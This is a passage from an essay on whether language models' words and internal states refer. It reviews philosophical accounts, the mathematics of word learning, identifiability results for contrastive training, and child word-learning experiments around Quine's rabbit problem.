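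This depends on whether a model can join a chain of uses. Luke intends, at least implicitly, to use "Peano" as others do, and Kripke requires such an intention to guarantee that new uses of a name continue the old ones. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even a lightweight intention of this kind. Koch assumes that models have no intentions but argues that they don't need any, because engineers guarantee the same continuity by building a language model to use words as its training texts do. Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds, such as "tiger" and "gold".

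The philosopher Mitchell Green objected that models, which build vectors from statistics, don't use words in "just the same way" as people. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that the claim was about what engineers design models to do, and that a model can continue a human practice by very different means.

Another reply to Koch, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that training continues the practice. Someone who counts how often "and" appears in philosophy books learns nothing from what Kant meant, and on this view a model is trained on internet posts in much the same way. The essay nonetheless concludes that a model's sentences can be true or false, because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. Similarly, a thermostat's display can be correct or incorrect although the thermostat has no intentions. The essay supports its account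 of training partly with ChatGPT's descriptions of how it works, which are weak evidence because a model can repeat public descriptions of language models without any access to its own workings.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that nothing can replace the intentions that models lack. Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. They argue that a model has nothing that could fix the word's meaning in this way, because it turns "bat" into the same vector in either sense and learns only to predict which piece of text comes next.

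The claim about vectors is true only of a model's first step. Later steps adjust each word's vector to its context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense. A model can therefore distinguish the two senses of "bat" without any intention to refer to one of them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the two clusters are still open to many interpretations, and that nothing in the vectors makes one cluster about mammals.

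They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the texts had the same statistics, training on English* would produce the same weights and outputs as training on English. They use this argument against the view that models are sensitive to whether a text is intelligible. It is less effective against the view that models inherit reference through history, because people on Twin Earth are also like us internally but refer to something else.

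The case does show how little a model needs in order to inherit reference. Two communities could write identical captions for identical photographs, even though "rabbit" refers to rabbits in one and to rabbit stages in the other. Training on either set of captions would produce the same network. If its words inherit their reference, the two copies refer to different things, and no examination of the networks could reveal the difference.

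If inheritance works, a model's "rabbit" refers to whatever ours does, but something else still has to settle what ours refers to. Koch accepts that versions of the causal account similarly push the question back to human language use if they depend on the information speakers associate with a name. That may be enough for someone who only wants the model's words to mean what people mean by them.

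### The job of an internal state

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its job is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts to survive. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared in its final form in 2026, apply this idea to the vectors inside language models. They argue that an internal state represents something in the world if it meets two conditions:

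- **Information.** The state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- **Selection.** Evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped the system.

The second condition allows for mistakes. Suppose a state is active when a rabbit is nearby, and also when a cat is nearby at dusk. Its activity correlates with the mixed category "rabbit, or cat at dusk". But if training kept the state because it helped the system find rabbits, its function is to indicate rabbits, and responding to the cat is an error.

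Coelho Mollo and Millière see two ways in which training could give a state such a job. The clearer one is fine-tuning, the further training that makes a chatbot more helpful, harmless and accurate. If fine-tuning rewards true answers, it keeps the internal states that help produce them, and it keeps those states because they carry information about the world. One can question this step because raters reward the answers they believe to be true, so some of the surviving states may have the job of tracking what raters believe.

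More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Researchers have found that a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions on the board, and that these states affect its outputs. However, a board game has few rules and a fully defined state, so it is a much easier case than the real world.

Adding images doesn't by itself solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to something in the world, from four other things that people call grounding. One of these, sensorimotor grounding, can connect a word's representation to a sensory one. Contrastive training does something like this when it brings the vector for "a rabbit" close to the vector for a photograph of one, but both vectors are inside the model. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We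 Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

In a blog post about the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model that takes in images needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. CLIP's training keeps whatever helps it match photographs with captions. One could say that a state produced by this training has the function of indicating rabbits, or only of indicating the sort of picture that people caption "a rabbit". If the state responds to a photograph of a very lifelike toy rabbit, it is in error on the first reading but may be working correctly on the second.

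### Can a job exclude parts and stages?

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, and some state in its brain triggers the snap. The state's job could be to indicate flies, food or small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these usually came together, so each description explains equally well how the frog's ancestors got enough to eat. Fodor argued that selection can't favour one of several properties that reliably go together. An experimenter can at least separate some of these properties by flicking a pellet past a frog to see what it does, but can't show an animal a rabbit without also showing it a rabbit stage.

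Someone who thinks function fixes reference could ask why the state was useful. Chasing and eating a rabbit both take time, and a momentary stage of a rabbit doesn't last long enough for either, so the natural explanation of the fox's success mentions a lasting animal. But a Quinean can redescribe the hunt as a series of encounters with stages that all belong to one rabbit, or with rabbit parts. The explanation in terms of parts is clumsier, since it has to add that the parts run, feed and die together, but both redescriptions predict the same meals as the natural explanation.

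We can prefer the first explanation only if we assume that simpler explanations, or those closer to the way the world is organised, determine a state's function. That assumption is reasonable, but it brings back something like Lewis's naturalness, without which function doesn't decide between the explanations.

Functions can still distinguish between systems. CLIP matches still photographs with captions, so it never had to follow a rabbit over time, and we can explain its success without mentioning anything that lasts. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's own position and its actions. If such a robot has to pick up a toy that has rolled behind a box, it will do better if some internal state carries information about the toy while the toy is out of sight. This gives us a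 reason to say that the state represents a lasting object, and we have no such reason for CLIP.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a model's training may lead it to divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts at all. A state with a definite function might then represent some other category that is useful for the task, rather than rabbits, rabbit parts or rabbit stages.

### Referential profiles

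Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that accounts based on history and function both treat reference too much like a line from one word to one thing. We can't inspect another person's private link to Paris, so we judge that they are referring to Paris because they can answer questions about it, tell it apart from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and return to the subject later. Rhee calls the structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and habits of correction a referential profile.

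Rhee accepts that language models can inherit reference, but points out that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how a model selects the right part of a profile in a given context. On Rhee's account, training turns the relations between words in human texts into relations between numbers, which the model uses to reconstruct the relevant profile. Rhee thinks this could give models a derivative form of reference that depends on language, but doesn't claim that they refer as people do. The evidence, which Rhee describes as indirect, comes from studies that find internal features corresponding to particular people, places and facts.

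A profile for "rabbit" would include how people count rabbits, when they say they have seen the same one again, and which mistakes they correct. This is much richer than a record of which scenes contain rabbits. But Quine designed his rival translations of "same" and "one" to fit these habits, so someone who favours the stage reading can reinterpret the whole profile. Rhee does give a better idea of what to look for inside a network. A set of connected features that supports counting, recognising and correcting would be stronger evidence of a concept than a single feature that is active for pictures of rabbits.

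### Inherited words and working states

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish basic from derivative reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet in the basic way, because an agent produced it. If the page blows into a faulty photocopier, the word on the copy also refers to him, but only because it derives from the original. They argue that a language model's words could refer derivatively even in sentences nobody has written before. A model that invents a new name for a new thing is harder to explain, because the name has no earlier use from which to inherit a referent. One solution they consider is that models have beliefs and intentions, in the undemanding sense that attributing these to a model explains its behavior well.

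Unlike a copied word, a model's internal state doesn't inherit a referent from earlier use. Nobody used CLIP's pattern of activity for rabbit pictures before CLIP existed. If that pattern represents anything, it must be because of what it responds to, how training shaped it and what the model does with it.

A word can therefore refer to one thing while the model's internal state responds to another. This may have happened in the network that learned from a child's head-camera recordings and linked "hand" to sand. If the network's words inherit their reference, "hand" still refers to hands, and matching it with a picture of sand was an error. But the network's internal state responded to sand, and that state determined which pictures it chose. Someone who wants to use the network to find pictures of hands needs to know what the state responds to, and can't learn this from the word's history.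 Similarly, a model's word "harmful" could refer to harm because ours does, while the state that makes the model refuse a request responds to the likelihood of a complaint.

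## What the mathematics of co-occurrence can and cannot settle

A model's training data partly determine what its internal state responds to by ruling out other candidates. Mathematics gives fairly clear answers about how fast data rule out wrong candidates and which ones they can never rule out.

Cross-situational learning narrows down a word's meaning by comparing the situations in which people use it. In its simplest form, the learner rules out any candidate meaning that is missing from a scene in which someone uses the word. Suppose there are 100 wrong candidates, each present in half of all scenes, independently of the others. The chance that a wrong candidate is present for all ten of the first ten uses, and so survives, is 1 in 1,024. The expected number of wrong candidates left is therefore 100/1,024, or about 0.1, and the learner has about a 91 per cent chance of being left with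 only the right meaning.

Learning a full vocabulary takes only about three times as many uses of each word. A learner of 60,000 words, with 100 wrong candidates for each, has six million candidates to rule out. Each use of every word halves the expected number left, so thirty uses of each would reduce it to 0.006.

These calculations assume a perfect memory. Holehouse and Blythe (2018), in *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory*, modeled a learner who forgets. Each candidate meaning has a strength, which rises by one whenever the learner hears the word and considers that meaning, and fades between uses. The learner rejects a candidate for good once its strength falls far enough behind another's. If memories last a few weeks, this learner can still pick up 60,000 words in 18 years from a typical amount of speech, as long as each use of a word doesn't suggest too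 many candidates.

A rival meaning that is nearly always present slows learning considerably, and one that is always present can prevent it. If the learner considers both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" whenever there is a rabbit, the word's associations with the two meanings strengthen at the same moments and fade at the same rate, so neither becomes stronger than the other.

### Equal likelihoods

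Probabilities lead to the same result without any crossing out. A learner's prior for a hypothesis is how probable it takes the hypothesis to be before seeing the data. The likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two for each hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{data} \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(\text{data} \mid h')}$$

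Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.90 that "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits, 0.07 that it applies to undetached rabbit parts and 0.03 that it applies to rabbit stages. All three hypotheses make a given scene equally probable, say 0.2. Multiplying each starting probability by 0.2 gives 0.18, 0.014 and 0.006, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 again. The same happens with every further scene, so even a million scenes leave the learner's probabilities unchanged.

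Even a small difference in likelihood would have changed this. If a rival made each scene 1 per cent less probable, then after a thousand scenes the rival itself would be about 23,000 times less probable relative to the others.

Learners with different priors usually come to agree if they see enough of the same data, because the differences in likelihood eventually outweigh the differences in the priors. Here they would never agree. A second learner that started with a probability of 0.90 on rabbit stages would still be at 0.90 after the same million scenes. The two would use the word identically and be equally confident about incompatible readings. A learner can therefore be confident, and even right, that "rabbit" applies to whole rabbits without getting any of that confidence from the scenes.

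Quine's rival translations credit speakers with exactly the same habits of speech, so nothing a speaker says can be more probable on one translation than on another. Data could count for or against a different version of the part reading, one that predicted different habits. For example, people don't mention every rabbit they see, and a learner might expect someone whose word meant "rabbit part" to speak at different times, perhaps when an ear twitched.

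### Infinitely many candidates

Many psychologists follow the popular version of Quine's argument, with its infinitely many candidate meanings, and conclude that nobody could learn a word by elimination alone. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, tested that conclusion mathematically. In their model, each use of a word brings a set of possible meanings to the learner's mind, and the learner keeps only those that have come to mind every time. They make two assumptions:

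1. The true meaning comes to mind at every use.
2. Every wrong meaning has some chance of not coming to mind.

If there are finitely many wrong meanings, the learner is bound to succeed in the end, because each of them will eventually miss a turn. With infinitely many, there could always be some that haven't missed one yet. Let $p_m(t)$ be the probability that wrong meaning *m* is still a candidate after *t* uses, given that the learner has already rejected every wrong meaning ranked above it. The probability that the learner has found the true meaning is then

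$$L(t) = \prod_{m=1}^{\infty} \left[1 - p_m(t)\right]$$

Blythe and colleagues prove that the learner can reach any level of certainty below 100 per cent in finite time if and only if the sum of all the $p_m(t)$ shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

For this to happen, some wrong meanings have to come to mind less often than others, but the differences can be tiny. In the main example, the wrong meaning ranked *m* comes to mind with probability $c/m^{\gamma}$, where *c* is 0.99 and γ is 0.01. The top-ranked wrong meaning comes to mind in 99 per cent of uses, and the millionth still does in 86 per cent. An infinite number of wrong meanings come to mind at every use, yet the learner eventually rules them all out. The last wrong meaning that the slowest learners rule out is nearly always the top-ranked one, so the number of uses before all but a fraction ε of learners have succeeded is roughly ln ε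 / ln *c*. All but one learner in a thousand succeed within about 690 uses.

If the probability that a meaning comes to mind falls only with the logarithm of its rank, the ranking may be too weak for the learner ever to finish. But in the case that Blythe and colleagues work out, this problem arises only once there are about 10¹⁸ wrong meanings.

They also drop the first assumption, since a child will often fail to think of the right meaning. A learner that ruled out every meaning that failed to come to mind even once would then have none left. Their alternative learner keeps a single guess as long as it keeps coming to mind. When it doesn't, the learner switches to whichever of the current candidates has come up most often so far. In simulations with 100 possible meanings, this learner could find the true meaning even if that meaning came to mind in fewer than half of the word's uses. It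 was slower, and the true meaning still had to come to mind more often than any single rival.

The second assumption is much harder to give up. If the top-ranked rival comes to mind in 99.9 per cent of uses, the formula gives about 6,900 uses, and at 99.99 per cent it gives about 69,000. If the rival always comes to mind, ln *c* is zero and no number of uses is enough. Blythe and colleagues accept this, and say that meanings that apply in exactly the same situations break the second assumption. To get around this, they assume that people find "rabbit" more plausible than "undetached rabbit part".

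In their model, though, a meaning is more plausible if it comes to mind more often, not if it is present in more scenes. A child who doesn't always think of rabbit parts on seeing a rabbit will eventually rule out that meaning, even though the parts were there every time. A child who always thought of the parts, and only sometimes of the whole animal, would rule out "rabbit" just as confidently. The model explains how repeated use can turn a slight preference into a settled meaning, but it doesn't explain where that preference comes from.

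Blythe and colleagues also suggest that more ordinary meanings "shadow" Quine's strange ones. Anyone who thinks of undetached rabbit parts will also think of rabbits, so a learner who rules out "rabbit" as a word's meaning also rules out "rabbit part". This helps someone learning the word "grass", who can rule out both meanings when the word is used for a lawn with no rabbits, but it doesn't help someone learning the word "rabbit", because that learner never rules out the meaning "rabbit".

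### Narrow and broad meanings

Data can favour one meaning over another even when both fit every example. Suppose someone points to three dalmatians and uses the same unfamiliar word for each. The word could mean "dalmatian" or "dog", but most people would guess "dalmatian", because if it meant "dog", three randomly chosen examples would be unlikely to all be dalmatians.

Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum made this reasoning precise in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007). If speakers choose their examples at random from everything the word applies to, the probability of *n* particular examples on hypothesis *h* is

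$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

where |*h*| is the number of things that *h* covers. They call this the size principle. With 10 dalmatians among 100 dogs, one example favours "dalmatian" by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 1,000 to 1. A learner who first thought "dog" was 20 times more probable would still prefer it by 2 to 1 after one example, but would prefer "dalmatian" by 50 to 1 after three.

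Whether the principle applies depends on how the examples were chosen. If the learner picks out three dalmatians and asks whether the word applies to each, the answer will be yes whether the word means "dalmatian" or "dog", so the answers don't favor either meaning. It is unclear whether the principle applies to captions, because people usually start with a photograph and then choose the words.

The size principle might seem to settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to their undetached parts. If there are 100 rabbits with 50 such parts each, the part reading covers 5,000 things and the whole-rabbit reading covers 100, so three examples appear to favour whole rabbits by 125,000 to 1.

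That calculation assumes the learner can see which thing the speaker chose, but the data record only a scene with a rabbit in it. On the part reading, a speaker could have produced the same scene by choosing any of that rabbit's 50 parts, so the scene's probability is 50 × 1/5,000, or 1/100, the same as on the whole-rabbit reading. If some rabbits had more parts than others, the part reading would make scenes with those rabbits slightly more probable. A defender of that reading could make the probabilities equal again by supposing that speakers choose an animal first and then one of its parts.

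A learner that recorded each example as a single object rather than a scene would break the tie in favour of whole rabbits. But it would have to divide the scene into whole objects before applying the size principle.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Children can often learn a word from a few examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude in *Natural Latents* that a child must do nearly all the work of finding possible referents before hearing the word.

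The argument is based on counting possible concepts. If a learner's scenes have just 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million different scenes. A concept either fits or doesn't fit each scene, so there are about 2 to the power of a million possible concepts. Each example with a yes-or-no label can at best halve the number of remaining concepts, so it would take about a million examples to single one out. If the learner had already narrowed the choice to 1,000 concepts, ten well-chosen examples would be enough. A child's eyes take in far more than 20 features, so without first narrowing the choice, the child would need more examples than there are atoms in the universe.

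But children could have this head start even with an enormous list of possible meanings, if they and adults both find the same few far more probable than the rest. Someone who tells a friend in the same town to meet at the station doesn't have to rule out every other station in the world. The counting argument shows that children's priors must be concentrated on relatively few meanings, but not why.

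Evolution may have given all children similar preferences, or the world may be organised so that any good learner would end up with them. The difference matters for neural networks, which share our world but not our evolutionary history.

Wentworth and Lorell's theory tries to make the second explanation precise. A latent, or hidden variable, is natural over a set of observations if it meets two conditions:

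- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the latent, the observations carry no further information about one another.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation on its own is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any small region gives nearly the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about how the molecules move in one region from their exact motion in a distant one.

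Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice is guaranteed to be able to work out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, the guarantee holds because any information the two observations share has to pass through Bob's latent, and redundancy means that Alice's latent consists of such information. Conversely, Bob could use either observation as his latent, so the guarantee holds only if each observation alone is enough to work out Alice's latent. If both latents are natural, Alice and Bob can each work out the other's.

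A test of the idea used a well-known dataset that gives the length and width of the sepals and petals of about 150 iris flowers. The test ran a clustering program twice from different starting points. In each run, a flower's cluster label carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing the label from one run left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the label from the other. The two runs therefore found nearly the same groups.

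This was an easy test, since both runs used the same program and the same four measurements, and each row of the data already described one flower. Two people could agree on every label even if one took the labels to apply to flowers and the other to flowers at the moment they were measured.

A second example, which is only a sketch, comes closer to the problem of stages. A simulation of a moving teacup might track every particle in it, but a much shorter description would give only the cup's shape and the path it follows. The shape stays the same, so it can be worked out from any one moment, and for someone who knows it, the particles at one moment reveal little more about the particles much later. The shape is therefore roughly a natural latent over time. The path is roughly a natural latent over the particles, because anyone who knows the shape can work out the cup's path from the path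 of a single particle. A noun such as "teacup" could then correspond to a cluster of similar shapes, and a verb such as "fall" to a cluster of similar paths. The sketch has large gaps. For example, it can't yet handle two objects in the same scene, and it doesn't specify which features of a shape matter.

The sketch gives a reason to expect learners to form concepts around whatever stays the same over time. The exact position of every hair on a running rabbit changes from moment to moment, so it isn't a natural latent over time, but the rabbit's species probably is. This reason doesn't apply to a model such as CLIP, which learns from separate photographs.

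Even watching video doesn't force a learner to choose between rabbits and rabbit stages. Each stage of a teacup, for example, is also teacup-shaped. At any moment, a variable that records whether something teacup-shaped is on the table has the same value whether the word "teacup" applies to one lasting cup or to each of its stages. Under the theorem, two latents are equivalent if each can be determined from the other, so it gives no reason to prefer either reading.

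The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide what they see into separate observations. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who want to communicate still have to work out which words go with which latents. Their results may explain why two minds pick up the same information from the world, which is a large part of why learning a word is so quick, but they don't settle what the word refers to.

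### What contrastive training can recover

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) proves results about contrastive training itself. It assumes that hidden factors produce each image and its text. The paper calls a factor "content" if it is always the same for both, as an object's shape might be. "Style" factors affect both but can differ between them, as colour does when an object's exact shade doesn't match the colour word in the caption. Other factors affect only the image, such as lighting, or only the text, such as phrasing.

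They prove that training can recover the content factors and nothing else, up to an invertible relabelling. In symbols, the encoder's output is

$$\hat{c} = h(c)$$

where *c* is the list of content factors and *h* is some function that one can reverse. The proof applies to an idealised version of the training score with an unlimited number of mismatched pairs. This score rewards the encoders for putting matching pairs close together while spreading the vectors out as much as possible.

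Suppose the only content factors are how far right an object is, *u*, and how high up it is, *v*. An encoder could satisfy the theorem by outputting *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. These two numbers together determine both positions, but neither number is the object's height. Daunhawer and colleagues call this block-identifiability, because the encoder recovers the factors as a group but may mix them within it.

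They checked the result on computer-generated scenes of objects such as cows and teapots, with captions that gave each object's shape, position and colour. The trained encoders kept the shape and position, and the image encoder mostly discarded the object's rotation, the spotlight and the background colour. The text encoder should have discarded the phrasing too, but a classifier could still identify from its output which of five kinds of phrase a caption used 48 to 80 per cent of the time. They attribute this to the proof's assumption that every factor varies continuously, whereas phrasing comes in distinct types. This is a substantial gap in the proof, because real captions are made of distinct words.

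Within those limits, the theorem helps with separable rivals. If lighting changes from photograph to photograph and captions never reflect it, the training objective doesn't reward a vector for "rabbit" that depends on lighting. But training can also drop things people care about. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) study captions that leave factors out or get them wrong, such as one that describes a large black cat as red and doesn't mention its size. They prove that the ideal encoders depend only on the factors that captions report faithfully, so more data of the same kind wouldn't recover the others.

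In LAION, a set of 400 million captioned images, the average colour concept appeared in about 2 per cent of captions, while the average concept in a group labelled "stereotypes" appeared in 0.0003 per cent. Two models trained on these data classified animals and objects better than emotions and personality traits. Captions mention emotions and traits less often, but these may also be harder to see in a photograph.

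According to the proof, the encoder doesn't directly use a factor that captions never mention, but someone could still predict that factor from the encoder's output if it tends to accompany one that captions do mention. If most photographs of rabbits had grass in them, a probe would predict grass well from the model's vectors even if those vectors depended only on rabbits.

Cai and colleagues prove only local recovery, which is weaker than what Daunhawer and colleagues prove. For example, someone who knows that a number is close to 2 can recover it exactly from its square, but without that knowledge they can't tell whether it was 2 or −2. Similarly, the encoders may give the same output for two very different states of the world. Cai and colleagues also point out that the idealised score and the one engineers use may have different best solutions.

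Later proofs cover more than images and text. In *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026), Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues prove block-identifiability for any number of types of data, such as images, text and sound, when training pulls each type's vector towards the average of them all. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) gives a similar result for factors that only some types of data share. This result requires, among other things, that factors specific to one type don't influence the shared factors, though the shared factors can influence them. A model also trained on sound and touch might therefore recover factors that captions leave out. It still couldn't distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts, because touching a rabbit always involves touching its undetached parts too.

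Vo and colleagues also show how far a trained network can be from the ideal. They gave models a photograph and a large set of captions, including misleading ones made by changing one word of a correct caption. A version of CLIP with retrained final layers ranked a misleading caption first for 23 to 30 per cent of photographs, depending on the kind of change. Their own method did so for 7 to 11 per cent. The two training scores have similar guarantees when there are only images and text, so the guarantees can't explain the difference. They also clearly don't ensure that a real model has recovered everything its captions share with its images.

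For systems that change over time, *DSReg* (2026) recovers each hidden factor separately, but not the factors' order or signs. Its training pairs are successive states of the world rather than images with captions. In the earlier example, an encoder could output −*v* and *u*, but not a mixture of the two. That would make a model much easier to study, because each output would track a single factor.

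Someone still has to say what each factor represents. Suppose one output gives the position of a rabbit and nothing else in the scene. It also gives the position of the rabbit's undetached parts taken together, and of its current stage, because these are always in the same place. In the computer-made scenes, the researchers could call a factor "object position" because they had built the scenes out of objects. A model that learns from photographs has no such record of what the scenes are made of.

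## Experiments on how infants and children take new words

Children hear words in scenes that fit many possible meanings, yet they usually end up using the words as the adults around them do. When the scenes fit two meanings equally well, children must favour one for some other reason. Psychologists find out which meaning children favour by teaching them invented words and recording what they then look at, point to or count.

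### Comparing one scene with the next

Smith and Yu (2008), in *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, tested 28 infants aged about 12 months and 27 aged about 14 months. Each infant watched 30 slides in less than four minutes. Every slide showed two made-up shapes while a recorded voice spoke two invented words, such as "bosa" and "manu". Nothing on the slide indicated which word went with which shape. But the infants heard each of the six words ten times, always with its own shape on the slide and with any one of the other shapes only about twice.

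In the test, infants heard one word four times while they saw its shape beside another shape. Infants who know a word tend to look longer at the thing it names. Both age groups looked longer at the right shape, as did 46 of the 55 infants individually. Each age group reliably preferred the right shape for four of the six words.

This is good evidence that infants can use several ambiguous scenes to work out which of the shapes a word goes with. But the experiment didn't rule out some other meanings that different scenes could have ruled out. Each shape had its own bright colour and never changed, so "bosa" could have named a colour. An infant could also have passed by associating "bosa" somewhat more strongly with its own shape than with the others. Smith and Yu point out that such an infant might not know that the word refers to one thing.

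### Keeping a single guess

An infant could succeed at this task in two ways. One is to keep a tally, for each word, of every shape that has appeared with it. The other is to guess a meaning, remember only the guess, and make a new one if the next scene doesn't fit. In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) tried to find out which method people use by testing adults, who can click on their guess each time they hear a word.

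In the first experiment, 15 students heard 12 invented words five times each. Each time, they saw five photographs and clicked on the one they thought the word referred to. If "zud" meant "bear", the photographs always included a bear, a different one each time, and no other kind of thing appeared with "zud" more than twice. Students who had guessed a word correctly were right a little under half the time when they next heard it. Those who had guessed wrongly were right 20 per cent of the time, the same as chance. They had seen a bear both times, but neither their clicks nor their eye movements suggested that they remembered the first one.

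Two further experiments gave students less to remember. In the first, 29 students saw only two photographs on one of the five occasions. In the second, 63 students saw only two on at least the first two occasions. With two photographs, a student who wrongly picked a door over a bear had only the bear to remember, but students who had chosen wrongly still did no better than chance, or barely better, the next time they heard the word. In the second experiment, they were slightly above chance in two of four comparisons. Trueswell and colleagues suspect that this was a fluke, though a weak memory for the other picture would produce much the same result.

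The average score still rose steadily. When there were always two photographs, it went from 50 per cent on the first occasion to 90 per cent on the fifth. Gradually building up a tally could produce this rise, but so could holding a single guess. If someone always remembered their guess, picked at random whenever it failed, and never saw the same wrong picture twice with a word, they would be right 50 per cent of the time on the first occasion, 75 per cent on the second and 97 per cent on the fifth. The students did a little worse, probably because they sometimes forgot their guesses.

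Children seem to track a single meaning for a new word. In *Two- and three-year-olds track a single meaning during word learning*, children on a pretend safari heard "I see a dax! Point to the dax!" while looking at photographs of two unfamiliar animals. After two trials with animals they knew, they heard "dax" again. If the animal they had pointed to was there, they tended to choose it again. If they instead saw the other animal from the first trial beside a new one, they chose at random. Wang, Luo and Li, in *Four- and six-year-old children track a single meaning*, found the same pattern in older children when it was clear what the speaker was referring to.

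Other results suggest that children can recover from misleading scenes. Bunce and Scott (2016) showed two-and-a-half-year-olds four scenes for each word, with four unfamiliar objects in each. When one object appeared in every scene and the others appeared only once each, the children matched the word to the constant object. They also did so when a competitor appeared in three of the four scenes, as long as it was missing from the third scene. These results are compatible with children making a single guess and dropping it when it fails, and also with their keeping a tally of how often each object appears with the word.

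The choice between the two strategies matters for inseparable rivals. A child who keeps a tally would have both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" under consideration, with equal scores. A child who keeps one guess would never compare them, and whichever meaning came to mind first would be confirmed every time.

The adults in these experiments can't tell us much about that first guess, because they already spoke English and were attaching new sounds to concepts they already had. When Trueswell and colleagues asked them at the end what the words meant, more than 95 per cent of their answers were ordinary nouns such as "cat" or "door", rather than broader or narrower ones such as "animal" or "Manx".

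### Busier scenes

A real living room contains many more possible referents than a slide does. *Easy Words* (Gleitman and Trueswell, 2020) describes an experiment in which adults watched 288 silent clips of parents talking to their young children. A beep marked when the parent said a particular word, which the adults had to guess. They correctly guessed 17 per cent of the nouns and 6 per cent of the verbs. More than half of the viewers guessed correctly in only 7 per cent of the clips, and the word in each of those clips was a noun.

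Gleitman and Trueswell conclude that children learn their first words mainly from rare moments when the referent is obvious. But the clips may make the task look harder than it is for a child. Samuelson and McMurray point out in *What does it take to learn a word?* that toddlers have short arms and hold things close to their faces. Recordings from cameras on children's heads show that often only one or two objects are in view when a parent names something. In another experiment, adults who watched clips filmed from the child's viewpoint got better at guessing a word as they saw more clips, while adults who watched clips filmed from across the room did not.

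It also depends on what counts as learning a word. Schoener, Johnson and Suanda (2025), in *Learning Partial Word Meanings From Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events*, showed 60 adults pages from children's picture books with the text removed. For each of eight invented words, participants saw nine pages whose text had contained the same English noun, such as "apple". In an earlier test, people shown a single page had guessed its noun only 4 per cent of the time on average. After seeing the nine pages, participants chose which of two new pages was more likely to go with the invented word, then guessed which English noun the word stood for.

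Participants named the exact noun 56 per cent of the time. When they got it wrong, they still chose the right page 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A second experiment with 60 other adults used only pages from which nobody in the earlier test had guessed the noun. These participants named the noun only 29 per cent of the time, but when they got it wrong, they chose the right page about as often as before (68 per cent).

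This has at least two possible explanations. Some people may have had a nearly right meaning in mind, such as "fruit" for "apple". Others may have picked up the general setting, since pages for "bird" and "flower" were often outdoors and pages for "hat" and "shoe" usually had people in them. *Partial Word Learning from Referentially Ambiguous Naming Events* (Schoener, Schoener and colleagues, 2023) examined the wrong guesses in the first experiment. People whose guesses were moderately close in meaning to the right noun still chose the right page more often than chance, but those whose guesses were far off did not. Having roughly the right idea therefore seems to have mattered, though the analysis can't show whether people had a nearly right meaning in mind or only a sense of the setting.

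People can therefore know which scenes a word belongs with before they know what it names. Contrastive training rewards a model for this kind of matching. A model that had learned only that "apple" goes with kitchens and orchards would match many captions to the right images.

### Wholes and parts

In psychology, the whole-object assumption is a learner's tendency to take a new word to name a whole object rather than a part or property of it. It would explain why children don't think "rabbit" means "ear". George Hollich, Roberta Golinkoff and Kathy Hirsh-Pasek tested how early this tendency appears and whether an eye-catching part can overcome it. According to Purdue News' *Young toddlers think in terms of the whole object, not just parts* (2007), they tested 48 children aged 12 and 19 months, a fairly small sample for three experiments.

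The children learned a new word for a wooden object made of two separable pieces. One piece had bright colours and patterns, and the researchers expected the children to attach the word to it. In the first experiment, the children then heard the word and saw the complete object beside the bright piece alone. Both age groups looked longer at the complete object. In the second experiment, they also looked longer at the complete object than at the duller piece.

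In the third experiment, the children's preference for the whole object depended on having learned the test word as its name. When they heard a different word in the test, or had heard no name for the object during training, they looked equally at the whole object and the piece. This makes it unlikely that they simply liked the whole object more or recognised it from before.

This result rules out "the bright piece" as the meaning the children had learned, since the bright piece was shown on its own and they looked at the complete object instead. But it does not rule out "undetached part". Only the complete object still had its parts attached, so a child who thought the word meant "undetached part" would also have looked at it.

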